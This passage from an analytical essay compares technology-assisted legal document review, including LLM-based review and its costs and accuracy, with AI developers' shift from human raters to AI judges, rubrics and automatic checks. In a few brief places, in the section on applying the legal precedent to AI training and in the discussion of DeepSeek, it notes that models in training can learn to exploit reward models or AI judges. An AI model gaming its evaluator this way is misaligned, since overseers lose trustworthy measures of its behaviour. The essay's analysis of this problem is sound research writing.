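|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
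| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The assisted teams read an average of 1.9% of the collection for each request. Waterloo kept its time to about 30 hours per request, partly by spending only three seconds on each of many documents. A reviewer reading 50 documents an hour would have needed 16,700 hours to read the whole collection.

Assisted review was far more precise than human review on average, but the difference in average recall was not statistically significant. Human reviewers had a little better recall on two of the five requests. The evidence that assisted review is cheaper and more precise is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it finds more of the relevant documents.

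The result also calls for caution because Grossman and Cormack chose the two teams, out of eleven in the competition, that they thought most likely to beat human review. Cormack had worked with one of them. The comparison therefore shows that assisted review can do better, not that it usually does. The human precision figures also depend on extrapolation. When a reviewer wrongly marked a document from the huge irrelevant part of the collection as relevant, that one mistake could count as many in the estimate. Grossman and Cormack argue that the sample helped the human reviewers, because it had a higher proportion of relevant documents than the full collection and so took less patience to review.

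They also examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed. By their own judgment, 65% of the misses were plain mistakes, 31% were misreadings of the instructions and only 4% were debatable. One plain mistake was missing an email whose writer expected to be "shredding" until 11 a.m., though nothing in the email shows what was being shredded.

Waterloo's reviewers read every document the team submitted, so its high precision came from both the software and the reviewers. The saving came from choosing better which documents to read.

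Later years of the competition produced similar results. According to CloudNine, a discovery company, the organizers concluded that several assisted teams between 2008 and 2011 had reached about the highest recall anyone could reliably measure, at far lower cost than human review.

In 2014, Cormack and Grossman compared ways of choosing which documents lawyers label to train review software. Some vendors chose them at random. In the alternative method, lawyers started with a keyword search and then kept labeling the documents that the software ranked highest. According to Tredennick, who read an advance copy, the study concluded unequivocally that the second method needed less human review to reach the same recall. When relevant documents are rare, lawyers who label a random sample spend most of their time on irrelevant ones.

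### From the first court approval to routine use

At the end of 2011, Pace and Zakaras could find no publicized case in which anyone had used software of this kind, and none of the eight companies they studied used it. Lawyers worried that it would miss a crucial document or lead them to hand over a privileged one. Outside law firms, which received about 70% of the money spent on producing documents, also had little financial reason to adopt it quickly.

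Within months, Andrew Peck, a federal judge in New York who had commented on a draft of Grossman and Cormack's article, accepted technology-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (February 2012). Both sides had agreed to use software but disagreed about how. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck treated it as settled law that courts would let a party use the method if it wanted to. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), he thought the method would be better but refused to make the city use it, holding that the party with the documents could choose how to search them.

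Other courts praised software review more strongly. Grossman and Cormack's list of opinions citing their work includes a 2014 Nevada order, *Progressive Casualty v. Delaney*, that describes it as "far more accurate" than human review or keyword searches. The judge still refused to let the insurer switch to software review after the insurer had agreed on another method with the other side.

Direct figures on use are scarce, but price surveys give some indication. ComplexDiscovery's *A Complete Analysis of the Winter 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* collected 53 responses, mostly from US lawyers and their suppliers. Respondents most often said that the older ranking software had no per-gigabyte price. ComplexDiscovery takes this as a sign that many customers get it as part of a larger subscription.

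Fourteen years after the first court approval, however, cheap software had not ended paid document review by people. Robinson (2026), in *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey widens the gap*, reports that 40 of 47 respondents gave hourly prices for both on-site and remote review by lawyers. About half put on-site review above $40 an hour, and about half put remote review between $25 and $40.

### Review by language models

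A lawyer writes instructions that explain what is relevant, and a language model applies them to each document without needing labeled examples. ComplexDiscovery's winter survey found a typical price of $0.11 to $0.50 per document. In *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey puts GenAI review answers in lower per-document bands* (Robinson, 2026), 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both methods put the model in a clearly lower price range than on-site lawyers, and none put it in a higher one. These prices exclude human quality checks and handling files the software can't read. Robinson is also the marketing chief of a company that sells such services.

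Prices may fall further. Benjamin Chi of the law firm Finnegan describes a price war that began in October 2025, when Relativity, which makes review software, began including AI review in its product. But Relativity declined to give figures when Cormack and Grossman asked how much use the subscription covered and what extra use cost.

A higher price doesn't guarantee better decisions. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* describes a vendor's test of nine models in which the most expensive finished next to last, though the exact order means little with only 100 documents.

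The most detailed test came from the law firm Redgrave in June 2026. It reviewed 45,004 documents from an opioid manufacturer twice, once with Relativity's language-model tool, aiR, and once with 24 reviewers and Relativity's older ranking software. An expert then labeled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result. Keeling, in *Results Are In*, which Relativity published, gives these figures:

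| Measure | Language model | Reviewers with older software |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Human hours | 18 | 1,123 |

The sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the recall figures are rough. The ranges are 78% to 94% for the model and 52% to 75% for the reviewers.

The model cut human hours by 98%, but it would cut costs by only 30% to 69%, before any quality checks. At $40 an hour, the reviewers would cost about $45,000. The model would cost $5,000 to $22,500 at the surveyed prices, plus $9,000 for 18 hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour. The saving would be larger for a bigger collection, because the lawyer writes the instructions only once.

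Cormack and Grossman reanalyzed the data and dispute that the model was better at the task. In the older process, reviewers could reject any document the software had found, and they rejected about a third of those the expert considered relevant. Nobody could reject the model's choices in this way. When Cormack and Grossman applied the same rule to both, the model's advantage disappeared.

| Who makes the final decision | Recall with the language model | Recall with the older software |
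|---|---|---|
| The reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software | 88% | 97.2% |

The 97.2% is also impractical, because reaching it would mean handing over every document the older software had put forward. Those documents made up about three quarters of the collection, and more than nine in ten of them were irrelevant.

After training on 2,000 of the reviewers' labels, Cormack and Grossman's method did about as well as the language model. At the reviewers' pace of 30 to 40 documents an hour, those labels would cost at most $2,600. Cormack and Grossman have an interest in methods they developed, and the case involves a single subject that the press has covered heavily, which may have helped the language model. But the result suggests that much of the saving was available before language models existed.

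Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the reviewers' own quality check showed they had found 100% of the relevant documents, when the true figure was 64%. The usual check looks only for relevant documents that the software has passed over, but the main errors here were human. When a reviewer reads a relevant document and wrongly rejects it, the check can't detect the mistake, and the software then learns from it.

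The expert was fallible too. Redgrave showed him the model's reasoning for 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the model had marked relevant. He changed ten to relevant and, according to Cameron, six more to borderline. By his revised judgments, he had initially missed at least 12% of the relevant documents. Cameron points out that nobody tested whether the model's reasoning could also lead him to change correct decisions, and that no second expert checked whether his changes were correct.

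In January 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* found no court that had ruled it reasonable to let generative AI decide which documents are relevant. On June 30, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a federal court in California treated this use of AI as another form of technology-assisted review. Robey-Phillips and Solinger (2026), in *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden*, report that the court let LinkedIn narrow the collection with search terms first and did not require it to disclose the model's error rate, elusion estimates or the number of people checking the model's work. LinkedIn had disclosed that people were checking samples.

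### How far the precedent applies to AI training

Document review supports the view that people are a poor gold standard. Researchers measured how often reviewers missed documents or disagreed, and the results undermined lawyers' long-held assumption that reading everything was the safest method. An AI judge that often disagrees with human raters may likewise be no worse than they are. Cormack and Grossman's software, trained on the Redgrave reviewers' labels, had a slightly higher overlap with the expert than the reviewers did, 36% against 32%. Software can sometimes average out the random mistakes of the people who labeled its training data.

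Document review also shows that human work shifts toward checking results once software does most of the review. On the Redgrave documents, 2,000 labels were enough for training, but measuring recall to within 5 points would take about 5,270. If only 1% of documents were relevant, measuring recall would take 19 times as many labels as training did. Prices may reflect the same shift. In Robinson (2026), *A complete analysis of the Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey*, more respondents chose the lowest prices for processing data than in the winter survey, while the share who put project management above $200 an hour rose from 26% to 43%. Each survey had only about 50 responses, so this is weak evidence.

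Replacing human judgment with software is riskier in AI training than in document review. Lawyers can check the software once on the documents it will actually classify, because a lawsuit's document collection is fixed. A language model's outputs change throughout training, so a developer has to keep repeating the check.

The documents also don't adapt to the software. Enron's employees wrote their emails years before anyone trained a classifier on them, so an error that affected 1% of documents stayed at 1%. In AI training, the model can learn to produce outputs that the classifier misjudges, so a rare error can become common, as happened in the earlier experiment with a planted flaw.

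In a lawsuit, the other side has a reason to look for mistakes in the document review. It can point to an email that should have been produced and ask the court to order another search, and the lawyer who certified the first search may have to answer for it. But WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) notes that courts rarely allow questions about the search method unless the other side can name a specific failure, which is hard to do without seeing the missing documents. An AI developer usually has no opponent with even this limited power, so it has to find its AI judge's mistakes itself or wait for users to complain.

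The judgments are also simpler, since a reviewer gives a yes-or-no answer about a document in a minute or two. Cameron notes that no comparable test exists for summaries or chronologies, which language models also write for lawyers, because they have no answer key. Most long AI tasks resemble a chronology more than a yes-or-no label, and their length makes checking more expensive. If 1% of agent runs contain a serious failure, measuring what share of those failures an AI judge catches takes the same 38,500 human verdicts as in the legal example. Those verdicts cost $30,800 at 80 cents each and about $25 million at $656 each, the price for a 27-hour task.

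## Whether human judgment limits AI development, and whether its cost drove the change in methods

Lawyers turned to software because having people read every document cost more than many lawsuits could justify. AI developers have also moved much of their judging to software, but this doesn't prove that a shortage of human judgment was slowing them down or that its price led them to change methods.

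### What a binding constraint predicts

An input is a binding constraint if more of it would speed up progress and more of the other inputs would not. In the simplest case, each unit of progress requires fixed amounts of human judgment and computing:

$$\text{progress} = \min\left(\frac{J}{a}, \frac{C}{b}\right)$$

Suppose one unit of progress requires 1,000 judgments and $10 million of computing. A developer with 5,000 judgments and $100 million of computing achieves five units, and half of its computing adds nothing. Judgment limits its progress, even though the judgments cost only $3.3 million at $656 each, or about 3% of the total. A small share of spending therefore doesn't prove that an input is plentiful.

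In this example the shortage shouldn't last, because the developer could double its progress for another $3.3 million. Judgment can limit progress for long only if money can't quickly buy more of it, perhaps because too few people are qualified or too few managers can check their work. Real developers can also replace some judgment with computing, so in practice they have to decide whether an extra dollar buys more progress when spent on judgment or on computing.

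If developers gain more by spending on human judgment than on computing, the price of the same kind of judgment should rise as they compete for it. Spending should also shift from computing toward judgment, and progress should be slower in fields where people have to judge the output.

### Zhu and Kang's estimate

Zhu and Kang (2025) make the best-known claim about spending in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They added up the estimated 2024 revenues of labeling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, and compared the total with the reported computing costs of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Labeling cost about 3.1 times as much. They concluded that human data would become the bottleneck for AI progress if the trends continued.

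They also examined two models whose developers had published their training costs. SkyRL-SQL writes database queries, and MiniMax-M1 is a general reasoning model from a Chinese company.

| | SkyRL-SQL | MiniMax-M1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 600 | 140,000 |
| Annotation cost at $100 per example | $60,000 | $14 million |
| Computing cost | $360 | $500,000 |
| Annotation cost divided by computing cost | 167 | 28 |
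| Price per example at which the costs are equal | $0.60 | $3.57 |

The $100 price is an assumption, not what either developer paid. Zhu and Kang note that annotation would still cost 17 and 3 times as much as computing if the true price were $10. But many examples cost far less than $10, such as the coding tasks DeepSeek extracted from GitHub. The computing figures are also low because they cover only a late stage of training and exclude the cost of pretraining the models.

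The 3.1 figure has a similar problem because it compares labeling companies' revenue from all their customers with the cost of the final training runs of a few models. Google was a major customer of Scale AI, but the models Zhu and Kang name don't include Google's Gemini. The training cost also excludes the experiments that precede final runs, which Epoch AI counts separately in its breakdown of OpenAI's computing in 2024. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that they exclude this research and the cost of building data centers.

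Including research spending reverses the result. Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, and Surge AI reported $1.2 billion, according to Dataconomy (2025), for a total of about $2.07 billion. OpenAI spent almost four times as much on research and development that year, $7.81 billion, according to TechSpot. Some of that money went to salaries rather than computing, but the comparison still favors labeling because it sets two suppliers' revenue from all their customers against one developer's budget.

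Zhu and Kang also report that labeling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute most of this growth to Mercor, whose annualized revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million, and don't expect it to continue. The 88-fold figure probably doesn't describe total spending, because an extra $99 million from Mercor could hardly have accounted for most of the growth in a market where Scale AI alone earned $870 million.

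### Spending since 2024

Spending on data has grown quickly since then. *A Stargate for Data* (DePue, 2026) puts payments to all data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding developers' spending on their own data teams. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. By July, Mercor claimed $2 billion in annualized revenue, according to *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026).

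Chinese developers buy from the same suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest developers spend about $500 million a year with US data companies.

Computing costs far more. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, including the cost of answering users' requests, according to Epoch AI. That is three times as much as in 2025. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing alone. They also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025.

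| Spending on data | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling companies' revenue, 2024 | Final training runs of leading models, 2024 | 310% |
| Scale AI and Surge AI revenue, 2024 | OpenAI's research and development, 2024 | 27% |
| Environments Anthropic discussed buying in a year | Anthropic's research computing, 2025 | 24% |
| Payments to all data vendors, 2026 | OpenAI's research computing, 2026 | 37% |
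| Payments to all data vendors, 2026 | OpenAI's total computing, 2026 | 14% |

Three of these rows compare the revenue of several or all vendors with a single developer's budget, so the true ratios for the industry are lower. Anthropic's share has probably fallen too. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $40 billion at an annual rate. A billion dollars a year is about 2.5% of that, though this total, too, includes the cost of serving customers.

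Spending on data apparently hasn't grown faster than spending on research, as it should have if judgment were the scarcer input. The increase in data spending from $2.07 billion in 2024 to $7 billion in 2026 is at most 3.4-fold, because the 2024 figure covers only two companies. OpenAI's research and development spending grew 2.5-fold in 2025, to $19.18 billion, and Barber and Denain expect its research computing to double again in 2026. To keep pace, payments for data would have had to reach about $10 billion. Developers' own data teams might account for the $3 billion difference, since one founder told Barber and Denain that developers were doing substantially more of this work themselves.

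DePue expects the balance to change. He forecasts that spending on data will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, because developers have used up most of the free text on the internet and will have to buy or create more. But a tenfold rise, which he calls quite reasonable, would bring the total to only $70 billion. OpenAI alone expects to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

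However, OpenAI forecast internally that its training data costs would fall from $500 million to $200 million a year, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. The date of the forecast is unclear, and training data can include licensed text as well as human judgments.

At these budgets, leading developers can afford expensive judgments. A billion dollars would buy about 750,000 judgments of 27-hour tasks at $1,330 each, the earlier estimate that includes checking and platform fees. That is more than half the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. The work would take 5.5 million hours, or about 2,700 people working full time for a year. Smaller companies and universities don't have such budgets, so the cost may limit them even if it doesn't limit the leaders.

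### Idle experts and scarce quality control

Prices give little support to the idea of a general shortage of experts. Some jobs for lawyers advertise $400 an hour, but pay for the same work has fallen more often than it has risen. Mercor also expects to keep a larger share of what its customers pay. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and it has told investors to expect 46% next year and 56% by 2030. If experts were becoming scarcer, their share should grow instead. However, companies give investors optimistic forecasts, and Mercor may plan to raise its margin by selling more software.

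The supply of people also looks large. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says Mercor has more than five million experts in its network. About 30,000 people, or 0.6% of that number, work on its projects each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Not all of the others are qualified for the work developers want, so a few specialties could still be short of people.

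The evidence for a shortage of reliable work is better. One founder told Barber and Denain that only the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality kept the company from earning more. A company that turns away business for this reason is short of something customers want and can't easily buy elsewhere. The scarce skill is turning many experts' opinions into consistent training material.

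Buyers have become more selective for the same reason. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes developers who train a model with and without a supplier's data to measure the difference, and who stop buying from suppliers whose data is messy. This comparison is the most direct test of whether an extra dollar spent on human judgment is worth more than one spent on computing. *AI 数据公司凶猛* also reports that OpenAI stopped using the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified after a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4%, even though people had reviewed the set before its release.

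### Slower progress where people have to judge

The prediction about progress has more support. Models have improved fastest in programming and mathematics, and METR found them much weaker on tasks that need human judgment. DePue argues that models would be as good at accounting, law and much of medicine as they are at software if developers had equally thorough data for those fields. He thinks the main constraint on automating the economy is collecting the knowledge held in private files and people's heads.

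Much of that knowledge is not human judgment of a model's output. A hospital's records or a company's undocumented procedures would help a model even if no rater ever compared two answers. DePue's argument therefore points more to a shortage of data than to a shortage of raters.

Slow progress in fields such as law doesn't show that a shortage of human judgment is the cause. Programming has more automatic checks than legal work, and its huge amount of public code gives models more to learn from. Legal work may also be harder for models in ways that more judgments wouldn't fix. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to add many expert judgments in one field, hold computing constant and see whether progress caught up with programming.

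OpenAI's recent progress is hard to reconcile with the idea that human judgment strictly limits AI development. Kourabi and Patel report that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from later training and more computing for reinforcement learning. If judgment had been a strict limit, the extra computing would have achieved nothing. But developers were also adding tasks during this period. Barber and Denain call creating tasks a key bottleneck because developers would waste much of any extra computing without varied, well-made tasks. Since computing and tasks grew together, OpenAI's progress can't show how much each contributed.

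DePue and Foody both expect human expertise to become more valuable as models improve. DePue compares a job to a chain in which every part has to work. If a model can do only 99 of a job's 100 tasks, the employer still needs a person, and data that teaches the last task may be worth far more than data that taught any earlier one. This could explain why developers pay a lot for rare specialties. However, Foody's company sells this expertise, and the argument assumes models won't learn the last task from the other 99.

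### Developers' stated reasons

In their papers, developers give cost as one of several reasons for moving away from human preferences. Bai and colleagues wanted AI systems to help supervise other AI systems as AI became more capable. They presented AI feedback as a way to control a model's behavior more precisely and with far fewer human labels. Saving money is very unlikely to have been their main motive for replacing human harmlessness comparisons. Human raters would have cost about $122,000, while Anthropic spent $433 million on computing the following year.

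Lee and colleagues gave cost more weight. Their paper on AI feedback starts from the difficulty and expense of gathering good human preferences.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper gives a different reason. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because models trained at large scale could exploit them. It added that retraining a reward model takes extra resources and complicates the process. Gunjal and colleagues turned to rubrics partly because preference-trained reward models are hard to interpret and can reward irrelevant features of an answer, and partly because they wanted a way to train on tasks that have no single right answer.

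Later rubric research does cite expense as a problem, as *DR Tulu* did with human-written rubrics. Researchers have therefore given cost as a reason to replace both human comparisons and the experts who write rubrics.

By 2026, people in the industry were citing results as the reason for the change in methods. One founder who sells training environments told Barber and Denain that developers concentrate on work that is valuable and quantifiable, and that office tasks are both. 凤凰网 gives a similar account. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding intelligent but were still too unreliable for much serious work, and the industry worried that progress would stall. Programming was the exception because software could check the code. Developers then spent billions of dollars on professionals who could write comparable tests for other fields.

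None of this evidence is conclusive. The methods that researchers and companies choose are a better guide than the reasons they give. Researchers often mention cost in an introduction because it makes a new method sound useful, and a company has little reason to announce that it chose a cheaper method over a better one.

### Cost compared with other explanations

The timing suggests that longer tasks did not force the change. Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* in 2022, when chatbots mostly wrote short answers. In 2024, OpenAI trained o1 on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and the best time horizon was still about an hour in March 2025. At GDPval's ratio, an expert needs 16 minutes to judge the output of a one-hour task. Developers had adopted both AI feedback and automatic checks before judging a single output took several hours.

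The number of verdicts could still have made human judgment too expensive. Suppose MiniMax-M1 attempted each of its 140,000 problems 16 times. Judging the resulting 2.24 million attempts at $0.67 each would cost $1.5 million, three times the computing bill. At two minutes per attempt, a thousand raters would need almost two working weeks, and training would have to pause after every batch until they finished. Even if the labor were free, the delay would be a strong reason to use software.

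But developers could already avoid most of that work by using a reward model. The 20,000 short comparisons needed to train one would cost about $13,400, less than 3% of MiniMax-M1's computing bill. In mathematics and programming, the practical choice was between a reward model and an automatic check, so using the check saved little on raters. Accuracy and resistance to cheating better explain why developers chose automatic checks.

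Cost still matters indirectly. A language model can exploit a reward model partly because people check too few of the language model's outputs. If people could judge every output accurately and instantly, developers wouldn't need a reward model. Developers used reward models to save money on human judgment, so the explanation that they abandoned these models because of their flaws overlaps with the explanation that human judgment cost too much.

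Cost is a weak explanation for the rise of automatic checks but a strong one for the use of AI judges on expert work. If human judgment were free and immediate, developers would still use automatic checks on math problems with known answers, because a tired rater would only add mistakes. For a legal memo, they would probably prefer a lawyer. Using an AI judge for such work sacrifices some accuracy, as GDPval's automated grader showed, and the obvious reasons to accept that loss are lower cost and greater speed.

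AI judges are also more consistent than a large group of raters, but they repeat their errors, so consistency alone is not a strong reason to accept lower accuracy.

### More money for experts, fewer comparisons

Developers have increased their spending on experts while relying less on human comparisons. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor started building training environments, according to Dataconomy, and 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese suppliers have also moved from supplying labels to supplying tasks and checkers. The change is far from complete, since DeepSeek still used a reward model to make R1 more helpful. The published totals also combine several kinds of work, so nobody can calculate from them whether spending on comparisons has fallen, or by how much.

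Those who think cost was unimportant can point out that developers spent the savings on hiring thousands of doctors and lawyers, which a company trying to avoid paying people would not have done. On this view, developers found a better training signal and then paid experts to extend it to new fields.

Those who think cost drove the change can reply that people often spend more on something when each unit becomes cheaper. In the earlier example, a rubric cut the cost of grading an attempt from $86 to $7.25. If the developer grades 20 times as many attempts, its total bill rises by about 70%, even though it changed methods to save money.

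Rising spending is consistent with both explanations for the change in methods, cost and better training results, but cost explains more of how developers spend the money. They now pay experts mainly for work they can reuse, such as grading criteria. Better training results alone could explain why developers want expert criteria, but not why they so often leave the grading to an AI judge that is less accurate than the expert who wrote the criteria.
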